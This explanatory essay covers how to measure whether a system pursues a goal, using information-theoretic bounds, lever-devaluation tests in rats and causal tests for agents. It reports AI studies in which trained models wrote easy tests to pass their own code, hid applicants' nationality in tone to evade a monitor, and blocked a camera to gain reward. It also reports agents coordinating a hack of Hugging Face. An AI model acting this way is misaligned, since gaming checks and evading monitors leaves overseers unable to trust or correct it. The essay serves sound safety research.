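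Someone judging a real system could easily make the same mistake, because a log of how often an assistant takes each action might look the same before and after training, even if the assistant has learned when to take each one. An observer who finds more bits at the target than at the actions should look for a missing variable, or a route to the target that bypasses the measured actions, before concluding that the system has an unusual kind of influence.

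Bits of optimisation measure the size of a change, whatever its direction. An agent that always takes the wrong key never gets the reward, yet it applies log₂(1 / 0.6355) ≈ 0.654 bits of optimisation to the reward. This is more than the matching agent's 0.396 bits, because failing every time is further from random behaviour than succeeding 72.9% of the time.

*Optimisation Measures* describes a remedy that Scott Garrabrant suggested. We rank distributions of outcomes by expected utility. The amount of optimisation is the smallest change to the default distribution that would make its expected utility at least as high as the agent's. KL divergence is one way to measure the size of that change. If utility is reward and the default is random choice, the matching agent still scores 0.396 bits. The agent with the wrong key scores 0 because the default already does better. The observer must choose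 a goal before using this measure, and the score still depends on the default.

### Compared with what?

The theorem holds for any reference distribution, but the number of bits can change enormously with the choice of reference. Wentworth lists several candidates, including uniformly random actions, the outputs of a neural network before training, and the first options that a search considers before it improves on them. The choice also changes what the bits measure. If the reference is an untrained network, for example, they measure what training added.

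Critics of the post objected that the most natural reference is often no action at all. When a player walks away from a video game, the game receives no button presses, not random ones. If the reference player never presses anything, a single press has zero probability under the reference, so the divergence is infinite and the bound, though still true, no longer limits anything.

In the key example, the same matching agent produces these figures under four references:

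| Reference | Bits at the choice | Bits at the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a random key | 1 | 0.396 |
| Always takes the red key | Infinite | 0.396 |
| Takes no key in 99% of episodes, a random key in the rest | 7.64 | 5.06 |
| Never takes a key | Infinite | Infinite |

A statement such as "this system applies five bits of optimisation to its target" therefore means little unless the speaker also names the reference. In the third row, most of the bits come from taking a key at all, and only one comes from taking the right key. Random choice is the reference to use for testing whether the agent responds to the door, while the third reference might be better for measuring how much the agent's presence matters.

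One participant in the discussion suggested a player who acts by habit, modelled on statistics about which buttons people usually press after which others. This would avoid the infinities as long as the habitual player has some chance of doing anything the real player does. Another participant replied that the choice was outside the post's scope, and compared it to asking where the probabilities in statistical physics come from. The comparison is reasonable, but an observer judging a particular system still has to make the choice.

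With uniformly random inputs as the reference, the bound limits how unlikely an event can be if the agent can make it certain. A commenter illustrated this with an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. A player can supply 36 million bits in an hour, so any event the player can guarantee in that time must have a chance of at least 1 in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ under random inputs.

This is trivial for a guaranteed event, as a critic pointed out, because random inputs would reproduce the winning sequence with at least that probability. The layer-by-layer version also covers partial success and shows where in the chain the influence disappears. If an agent applies 0.81 bits after the second room, automatic events in the third room cannot bring the total back to 0.9.

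### Small causes with large effects

Small acts can have enormous consequences, especially when other optimisers get involved, and this may seem to conflict with the theorem. For example, someone could press a button that starts a factory, which would then rearrange far more matter than the person ever touched.

One commenter offered an example in which a later step seems to increase the bits of optimisation. In a whole-number version of it, a machine receives a number from 0 to 127, each equally likely. It divides numbers below 64 by 4 and all others by 2, rounding down. An agent placed before the machine makes sure that the number is always below 64, which is 1 bit of optimisation. Because the machine compresses low numbers more, the agent's optimisation seems to be more than 1 bit when measured at the machine's output.

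Influence can grow along a chain if we measure it by how much the agent reduces the outcome's entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the result. Before the machine, the agent reduces the entropy from 7 bits to 6. After the machine, the entropy is 5.5 bits without the agent and 4 bits with it, so the reduction has grown from 1 bit to 1.5. The KL divergence is 1 bit both before and after, because the agent only ruled out results that together had a probability of one half.

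In a more dramatic case from the same discussion, someone sends a few lines of code to a remote server, and the code starts a superintelligence that transforms the world. This takes few bits, because the chance of producing those lines by random typing isn't astronomically small. Wentworth accepted this, but replied that the sender still can't choose what the superintelligence will aim for without supplying more bits. Similarly, if the red key started a red paint factory and the blue key a blue paint factory, a single choice could determine the colour of a million houses, but the agent could choose only between red and blue.

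The theorem credits the agent only with the difference its own choices make, not with what the environment contributes. This seems sensible, but a low number of bits doesn't mean a system is safe. Deciding whether to start a disaster takes only one bit when the baseline is a coin toss. Assessing the potential for harm also requires knowing how bad the available futures are and what in the environment could magnify a small cause.

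### Steering requires information

So far the reference has been another agent, but Wentworth later proved a theorem that uses a "blind" version of the agent itself. The blind version takes each action as often as the agent does, but at random, so its actions don't depend on what the agent observed. The matching agent takes each key half of the time, so its blind version is the random agent from before. The agent that always takes red behaves just like its blind version.

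The theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an action A and an observation O, it is

I(A; O) = Σ P(a, o) log₂[P(a, o) / (P(a)P(o))].

If X is the outcome, the theorem states that

KL(P(X) ‖ P(X | do(A))) ≤ I(A; O).

Here do(A) means that A keeps its usual distribution but no longer depends on O, whereas do(A = red) would force one particular action. Wentworth calls the left-hand side the do-divergence.

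The proof has two steps. First, the divergence between the two distributions of X can't exceed the divergence between the two joint distributions of X, A and O, because looking at more variables never makes two distributions harder to tell apart. Second, the probabilities of O, and of X given A and O, are the same in both joint distributions, so they cancel. This leaves the average of log₂[P(A | O) / P(A)], which is the mutual information between A and O.

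In the key example, the matching agent's choice reveals the door's colour exactly, so the mutual information between choice and colour is 1 bit. The agent can therefore apply at most 1 bit to the reward compared with its blind version, and it applies 0.396 bits. The agent with poor eyesight matches only 55% of doors, so its mutual information is 0.0072 bits, and it applies 0.0041 bits to the reward. An observer who watched only this agent's rewards would need about 2,400 episodes to collect 10 bits of evidence that it uses the colour.

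Pinsker's inequality turns the bound into a limit on success rates. If an agent's success probability is g higher than its blind version's, its actions must share at least 2g²/ln 2 bits of information with its observations. For the matching agent, g is 0.3645, which gives at least 0.38 bits. An observer can calculate this minimum without seeing the agent's observations, but has to know how often the blind version would succeed, either from a model of the task or by shuffling the agent's actions between episodes.

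Wentworth's own example was Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches gas molecules in a box and opens a door to let them through in one direction only. If the demon gets all n molecules onto one side, each molecule is confined to half the space it would have if the demon opened the door blindly. The divergence is then n bits, so the demon's actions must share at least n bits of information with its observations. Physicists usually explain the demon's limits with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum entropy increase for each bit of stored information. Wentworth found this unsatisfying because Landauer assumed the second law of thermodynamics to derive that minimum. The do-divergence theorem doesn't assume the second law, and it also applies to systems that don't involve heat.

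A commenter asked why the demon couldn't just watch a small region around the door. The theorem allows this, since what counts is the total information that the demon's actions share with its observations. But the theorem assumes that the agent's actions don't affect what it observes, which is true for a single choice made after a single look at the door. For an agent that looks, acts and looks again, an analyst would have to extend the argument or treat each decision separately.

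Information is necessary for this kind of steering but doesn't guarantee success. The agent that always takes the wrong key also has 1 bit of mutual information with the door. The colour sensor wired to a gripper does too, so we can't use mutual information to determine whether a system acts for the sake of the reward.

### Blind and sighted controllers

The idea is older than Wentworth's theorem. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) compared controllers that ignore the state of a system (open-loop, like a handbrake) with controllers that measure it first (closed-loop, like a thermostat).

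Touchette and Lloyd measured control as a reduction in entropy. Let S be the initial state of the system, S′ its final state and A the controller's action, and write H for entropy. Their theorem is

H(S) − H(S′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(S; A),

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve from any initial distribution. Each bit of information about the state is therefore worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

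The proof groups the cases by the action the controller takes. Within each group the action is fixed, so a sighted controller does exactly what a blind one would do, but starting from a selection of the initial states instead of all of them. The blind limit therefore applies to each group, and averaging over the groups gives the theorem. ΔH_blind has to cover every initial distribution because the states in a group may be distributed quite differently from the states as a whole.

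Their simplest example has the same structure as the key and the door. The system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, because flipping the bit leaves both values equally likely. A controller that reads the bit can flip it whenever it is 1, so the bit always ends at 0. This removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. If the sensor is sometimes wrong, both figures fall by the same amount, so the bound is exact in this example.

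In other tasks the bound can be loose. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks one of 32 five-digit binary strings. If the player enters the same string, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. A player who can see the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the output's entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind player can reduce it by 1 bit, so the theorem implies that the sighted player used at least 1.17 bits of information, well below the 4 bits that player actually used.

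An observer can tighten the bound by changing the test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always wins, and the theorem implies at least 3 bits. If a wrong guess also randomizes the output, blind players can no longer reduce the entropy, and the bound rises to the true figure of 4 bits. A test therefore reveals more about what an agent knows when agents without that knowledge do worse on it.

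The theorem has uses outside the study of agents. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies related ideas to reducing drag in turbulent flow, and notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the result from entropy to a wider class of convex cost functions.

Low entropy can be a strange goal, however. In the key example, the agent that always takes the wrong key has the most predictable reward, because it never gets a reward. Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't immediately help. ΔH_blind allows any initial distribution, so in an expected-utility version, the blind agent could choose a world in which every door is red and always take the red key. It would succeed with probability 0.729, the same as the sighted agent in the original task, so the comparison would show no benefit from information. A discussion of the proof identified this problem, and the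 guide lists a version for expected utility among its open questions.

### Aiming for a chosen distribution

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the theory of agents, proved a related theorem for agents that aim for a particular distribution of outcomes. The goal can be certain success or a deliberately random mix, as when a poker player varies raises, calls and folds so that opponents can't exploit a fixed habit.

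Let G be the goal distribution and S the state of the world before the agent acts. We can define the loss of a policy as the average divergence between the goal and what the policy achieves in each state:

L = Σ P(s) KL(G ‖ P(X | s)).

Let L* be the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve with the same distribution of states. If a policy has a loss of 0, then

I(A; S) ≥ L*.

The earlier results imply that a policy with no loss must have mutual information of at least L*. Such a policy produces exactly G in every state, so the loss of its blind version is the average divergence between the outcomes of the sighted and blind policies. That divergence can't exceed the divergence between their actions, which is the mutual information. The blind version also can't do better than the best blind policy, so its loss is at least L*.

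For imperfect policies, the theorem adds a correction that shrinks towards zero with the loss. One explicit form, which follows from the same method of proof, is

L* ≤ (√I + √L)² + c√(L/2), where c² = Σ P(s)[ln P(s)]².

I, L and L* are here in natural units, or nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

In the fellow's main example, an agent has to go outside in suitable clothing, and it rains half the time. The agent can take an umbrella, leave it at home or stay in. It succeeds only if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. The best blind policy chooses randomly between the first two options with equal probability, so L* is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time in both kinds of weather, its loss is 0.010 nats, and the formula implies that its actions share at least 0.49 nats (0.71 bits) of information with the weather.

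The Touchette-Lloyd theorem implies nothing here, because a blind agent that always stays in makes its result completely predictable, which removes the full bit of entropy. The successful agent removes only 0.92 bits because it occasionally fails. The newer theorem avoids this problem by treating certain failure as infinitely far from the goal.

A tighter bound is also possible here. An observer who guesses that it is raining when this agent leaves with an umbrella, and that it is dry otherwise, will be wrong at most 1% of the time. That error rate alone requires at least 0.92 bits of mutual information. But this argument depends on knowing which action suits which weather, and the general theorem is for cases where no simple guess is available.

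The choice of goal also affects how strong the theorem's bound is. If the goal in the key example is to get the reward with probability 1, even the matching agent has a large loss, because it can't prevent the key from getting lost. The bound is then only about 0.12 bits of information. If the goal is instead to get the reward with probability 0.729, which the matching agent achieves exactly, the bound rises to 0.396 bits.

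To apply the theorem, an observer has to find L*, and the fellow's post describes a method for doing so. It starts from a blind policy that gives every action the same probability. It then repeatedly increases the probability of actions that make the goal's outcomes more likely than the current policy does, and decreases the others:

πₙₑw(a) = π(a) Σ P(s) Σ G(x) P(x | a, s) / P(x | s, π).

The method converges to the best blind policy if, in every state, some action can produce each outcome that the goal requires. In the key example, one step would turn a policy that takes the red key 90% of the time into an even split. The observer can apply the method without access to the agent, using the rules of the environment, the goal and the frequencies of the different states.

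The fellow relied heavily on two AI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the proofs. The proof for the zero-loss case is short enough to check by hand, and the algorithm belongs to a family that statisticians have used for decades. The correction for imperfect policies is more complicated and deserves more independent checking.

These theorems all concern information about the current state of the world, such as the colour of the door or the weather. An agent's actions must also suit the rules of its environment, such as which key opens which door. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much a policy reveals about those rules. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about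 them, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, that is 10 bits. An observer can learn this much from the policy, but the system following it need not store the information in any usable form.

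## Changing the outcome or the path to see whether behaviour follows

A planner, a trained policy and a colour sensor wired to a gripper can all pick the key that matches each door's colour, but an observer can tell some of them apart by changing what the keys do. Suppose someone swaps the locks, so that the red key opens the blue door and the blue key opens the red one. The agent learns of the swap, perhaps by watching someone else try the keys, and then sees a red door. The red key now cannot earn the reward, and the blue key has a 0.729 chance of earning it. An agent that chooses keys to get the reward will take the blue key, but one that habitually matches colours will take the red key again.

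The general method is to change what an action leads to, let the system learn about the change, and see whether the action changes. Psychologists began using tests like this in the 1980s to find out whether rats press levers in order to get the food.

### Levers, food and habits

*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by the psychologist Adams. Animals learned a simple action that brought them food, such as pressing a lever. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the animals developed an aversion to the food. When the animals went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those with only moderate training pressed it less. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

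The final test has to be run without food. If pressing still delivered the food, each press would have an unpleasant result, and trial and error would reduce pressing even in a rat that didn't know what the lever delivered. Without food, the rat will press less only if it combines two things it learned separately: that this lever delivers this food, and that this food makes it ill.

The same precaution applies to an artificial learner. A policy-gradient learner that matches colours 99% of the time would eventually change its choices after the locks were swapped, but with the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier, it would need a few hundred episodes to reach even odds of choosing correctly. A planner whose model included the swap would change its choices immediately. An observer should therefore look at the first choice after the swap, or turn off rewards and updates during the test.

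Many later experiments use two levers with different foods, because a rat that feels ill or full may press any lever less. In a protocol from *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, rats had an hour of unlimited access to food pellets or sugar solution, then ten minutes with both levers and no food. The researchers repeated the test with the other food and calculated

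devaluation index = (presses for the valued food − presses for the devalued food) / (all presses).

A rat that presses 60 times for the valued food and 20 times for the devalued one scores 0.5, while a rat that ignores the devaluation scores about 0.

Contingency degradation changes the connection between the lever and the food while leaving the food as attractive as before. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then receives the same food whether it presses or not. The animal presses less, which suggests that it tracks whether pressing makes a difference.

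The rat experiment closest to swapping the keys is the reversal in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*. For five days, each lever delivered the food that had previously come from the other. The researchers then devalued each food in turn. A rat that has learned the new pairings should now avoid the lever it would have preferred in the original test.

All three changes have a version in the key example:

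| Change | What happens at the door | Expected reward, matching key | Expected reward, other key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The matching key earns 1 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Outcome devaluation | The matching key costs 1 | −0.729 | 0 |
| Contingency degradation | The reward follows with probability 0.729 whatever the agent holds | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Reversal | The other key earns 1 | 0 | 0.729 |

An agent that matches colours out of habit presses the matching key in every row, while one that acts for the reward switches keys after devaluation and after reversal. Contingency degradation is a weaker test here, because it leaves an agent that acts for the reward with no reason to prefer either key, so the agent may go on matching. Rats, by contrast, have a reason to stop pressing, because pressing takes effort.

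*Place vs. Response Learning* describes the usual criterion, under which behaviour is habitual if it continues after the devaluation and goal-directed if it stops. An animal's behaviour can change from one to the other. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts Adams's discovery, replicated in a long series of studies, that devaluation affects rats after moderate training but not after extensive training. The overtrained rats had learned to press because pressing brought food, but they kept pressing after the food was devalued. A single test of an AI system may likewise give a result that holds only for one stage of its training.

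### Defining agents by how they adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any agent could, but it would stay the same size in a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

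The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of cheese, and choosing left gives it a 0.3 chance. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, choosing right gives a 0.3 chance and choosing left a 0.7 chance. A mouse that learns of this change and wants the cheese will choose left.

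To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal graph. Each ordinary variable V gets a mechanism variable Ṽ, which determines how V depends on its parents. In the key example, R̃ is the rule for which key opens which door, K̃₁ describes what the first room does to a key, and Ã is the agent's policy. A change to a mechanism applies in every episode, so the agent can learn about it. Replacing the key in the agent's hand during one walk changes only K₁, K₂ or K₃ in that episode, so the policy cannot adapt to it.

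If swapping the locks changes the policy, the graph has an arrow from R̃ to Ã. The policy may also respond to changes earlier in the chain. Suppose the first room turns red keys blue and blue keys red. An agent that wants the reward and knows about the room will take the key that doesn't match the door, so there is an arrow from K̃₁ to Ã as well. But changing the loss rate in that room wouldn't reveal the arrow, because the matching key is the better choice whenever some keys survive. To reveal it, the experimenter has to change which action is best.

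Further interventions show which of these variables the agent cares about for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from W̃ to Ṽ terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W̃ when nothing downstream responds to W any more;
- V's mechanism stops responding to W̃ when nothing downstream responds to V any more.

The arrow from R̃ to Ã is terminal. The first condition holds because nothing in the graph is downstream of the reward. The second holds because an agent that receives a random key whatever it picks has no reason to respond to a swap of the locks. The arrow from K̃₁ to Ã isn't terminal for an agent that wants the reward. If the key it held after the second room no longer depended on the key it held after the first, this agent would stop caring how the first room worked. An agent that only wanted to leave the first room with a red key would still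 care. The test can therefore distinguish an agent that wants the reward at the door from one that wants a red key in the first room, although both might take the same key when the door is red.

The full procedure tests every pair of variables, including the mechanisms. For each pair, it changes one variable, holds everything outside the pair fixed, and checks whether the second variable responds. It then labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility (something an agent cares about) if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The key example has six ordinary variables and six mechanisms, which makes 132 ordered pairs, and each may need testing under several settings of the other variables. Running that many tests is feasible in a simulation but hard almost anywhere else.

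Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- Agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism.
- An agent with several equally good policies always chooses among them in the same order.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows going into them.
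- The experimenter can set each mechanism to any deterministic rule.

Assuming that an agent responds optimally is a strong assumption for real systems, and it rules out an agent that wants the reward but misunderstands the locks. The assumption about separate groups fails when a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure then treats them as one agent. With weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find decisions that respond to the changes, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

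The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph leaves out a variable that the agent cares about, the procedure labels that variable's parents as utilities. Without R in the graph, the agent would seem to care about the key it holds at the door. Similarly, an agent that opened the door only to reach something behind it would seem to want the door open if the graph ended there.

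### Does the training process count as part of the agent?

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep working as before and make the room colder, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. By the same definition, a trained policy that no longer learns generally isn't an agent on its own, but the training process that produced it is.

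This test helps to separate the systems that match keys and doors. A planner that knows the locks have been swapped changes keys, while a fixed policy and the colour sensor both keep matching. To tell those two apart, the observer can remake each system the way it was first made, but with the locks swapped. A new policy trained with the swapped locks takes the other key. A new sensor would be the same as the old one, because the engineer who wired it wanted only matching colours.

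The choice of parts can also affect the analysis of systems that are still learning. In actor-critic learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts their reward. Kenton and colleagues describe a plausible graph in which the critic is the only agent. An analyst using that graph would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. Their procedure finds two agents, a critic that aims to predict accurately and an actor that acts on those predictions. A less detailed graph shows the two as one agent, which does have an incentive to influence the reward.

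### Separating the reward from what usually comes with it

A fixed policy can't learn that the rules have changed, but an observer can still test what it follows. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), agents learned simple video games in which the reward always appeared together with something else. The experimenters then separated the two, keeping the rules the same and everything the policy needed visible on the screen.

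In CoinRun, the agent runs from the left side of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that training with coins throughout the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

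Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in a maze game to reach cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a larger region near the corner during training improved performance, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting occasions when the red line blocked the way. The training reward was consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape, so this result shows which goal the agent had learned, not that it had learned the wrong one.

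In the game most like the key example, each key opens one chest, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys, a step towards the reward, seems to have become a goal in itself.

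Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the policy's behaviour matched its critic's value estimates. In 950 images from CoinRun, the critic gave much higher values to positions at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's predictions were highest just before the agent passed through the wall, so an agent following them should have stayed there or gone back. Instead, it kept moving right in all 114 cases. A system's value estimates therefore don't necessarily show what its policy will do when conditions change.

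These failures differ from incompetence, but an observer who sees only that the reward has fallen cannot tell the two apart. Langosco and colleagues made the distinction exact by testing whether a policy's movements better fitted an agent with some goal or an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid, the probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that went skilfully to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved.

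### Learners that change their own future inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) applied the test to training in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They ran experiments to find out when a learner meant to maximise only its immediate reward would give up some of it to improve its future situation. They were concerned that recommenders could predict clicks more accurately by changing their users.

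Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma between the learner and its own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should therefore always defect, even though always cooperating would earn more in the long run. A simple policy-gradient learner did defect.

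The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method for tuning many learners at once. After a fixed number of rounds, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacements, the learners often cooperated. Each one still updated its policy using only immediate reward, but the replacement step favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

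To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the game after every round. Cooperating still improved the next round, but the benefit went to whichever learner took over that copy instead of the one that had cooperated. This closely resembles contingency degradation. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without population-based training, except in some small populations with frequent replacements, where it remained as high as 20%.

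Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round, so a longer time scale wasn't the only cause. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation tends to occur together with high rewards. Q-learning, a TD method that learns a value for each action, can mistakenly credit cooperation with those rewards even without selection. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and in none when the learners moved between copies. But these runs began with an artificial bad memory of defecting, and without it the learner always learned to defect.

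In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also sped up changes in the users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Moving recommenders between copies of the service didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the groups of users had become too different for one recommender to suit them all. A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't show that a training process ignores later effects.

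### Stopping later rewards from shaping earlier actions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to remove this influence deliberately. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to reward later in the episode. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) uses only the reward for the current step, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. If r is the immediate reward and rᴬ the overseer's approval, a MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises

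r(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

In the key example, an overseer who expected matching keys to work would approve of them, and the agent would learn to take them. If someone then swapped the locks without the overseer's knowledge, a new round of MONA training would still produce an agent that matched colours, while ordinary reinforcement learning would produce one that took the other key. If the overseer's beliefs changed instead, MONA training would produce a different behaviour and ordinary reinforcement learning would not. The swap would therefore show that two agents that had behaved identically were trained towards different targets.

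Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on tasks where an early step could make a later reward easier to get. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and received reward if it passed those tests. The model also received reward for valid and correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its programs scored well on these tests and badly on a separate set of good ones. Under MONA, with the same rewards for each step, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set. Both patterns held across ten training runs per method.

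In another task, which includes a direct test of cause and effect, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The applications were artificial, and the correct decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and the applicant's nationality in all of them. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning made better decisions than should have been possible without knowing nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor.

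The experimenters then changed the nationality in each application but nothing else. This greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but had no effect on the MONA model's. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low. For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that she had very little disposable income.

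In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention it. The experimenters think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The monitor's penalty therefore can't fully explain the model's silence, even though the penalty encouraged it.

The last task is a simulation in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Blocking the camera is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With a horizon of one step and a good overseer, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera.

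MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each episode and used the result as the approval for the first step. Nationality then affected the decisions again. This fits the earlier example, in which redistributed rewards led even a myopic learner to take the right key.

The method can't prevent an undesirable action that earns its reward in a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Writing in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems available then. The comparison is still useful to an observer. If the same rewards produce a behaviour only when training can connect an early step to a later one, the later reward probably helped to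 produce it.

### Ways the test can mislead

An agent that doesn't know about the swapped locks will keep matching colours even if it cares only about the reward. Experimenters check whether rats have learned that a food has lost its value by offering it to them. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that had learned to associate the food with illness ate much less of it, including in the box with the lever. They still pressed the lever as often as rats without the aversion, so a failed devaluation doesn't explain their persistence. Before watching what an AI system does, an observer could ask it which key opens the door or check its predictions. A correct answer doesn't prove that the system uses the information when it acts, but if the answer is wrong, the test can't show whether the system cares about the reward.

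Some systems can't respond to a change. A policy that sees only the colour of the door can't represent the state of the locks, and an agent with no blue key within reach can't switch to one. There may also be too little time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing adaptation on several time scales, since a cold person can put on a coat in a minute while a species may need thousands of generations to grow thicker fur. They also separate the speed of adaptation from its quality, which an observer can measure by how much reward the agent loses after the change. A report that a system "doesn't adapt" should therefore include how long the system had, what it could learn from and which other actions were available.

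The opposite mistake is to credit a system with pursuing the reward when it has only learned both responses. Suppose training included normal and swapped locks, with a sign on the wall showing which was in use. A table with four entries, one for each combination of sign and door, would pass the swap test immediately. To rule this out, the observer needs changes that didn't occur in training, such as a new colour or a room that changes keys. Combining changes also helps, because ten changes that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. A system that responds correctly to combinations that weren't in its training probably isn't looking up its answers. It is hard to show that a test is new to a language model, because its training data may contain something close to almost any puzzle.

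Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the consequences. An agent might take the blue key because the new lock looks unfamiliar, just as a sick rat might press less because it feels sick. The observer can make an equally noticeable change that doesn't affect the reward, such as repainting the lock, and check that the choice stays the same. Another check is to combine changes. If the observer swaps the locks and the first room also reverses the colour of every key, the matching key is the right choice again. An agent that follows the consequences should go back to it, while one that reacts to anything unusual has no reason to.

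Such comparisons are rarely available for events outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But we can't tell from the record of one uncontrolled episode whether the agents would have acted differently if the hack had led to something else.

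## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer who can't change what an action leads to can still measure how well a goal predicts the recorded actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He contrasted two ways of making such predictions. In the physical stance, we work from the system's construction and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would serve those desires.

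*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of three systems. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third system is a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, so "it wants to win" is much simpler.

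### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps what the system has just seen and done to its next action. An agent has a goal and takes one of the best actions for reaching it, except that it slips with some probability. The observer calculates how probable the recorded actions are on average across all the devices under consideration, L_device, and across all the agents, L_agent. Starting from even odds,

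P(agent | actions) = L_agent / (L_agent + L_device).

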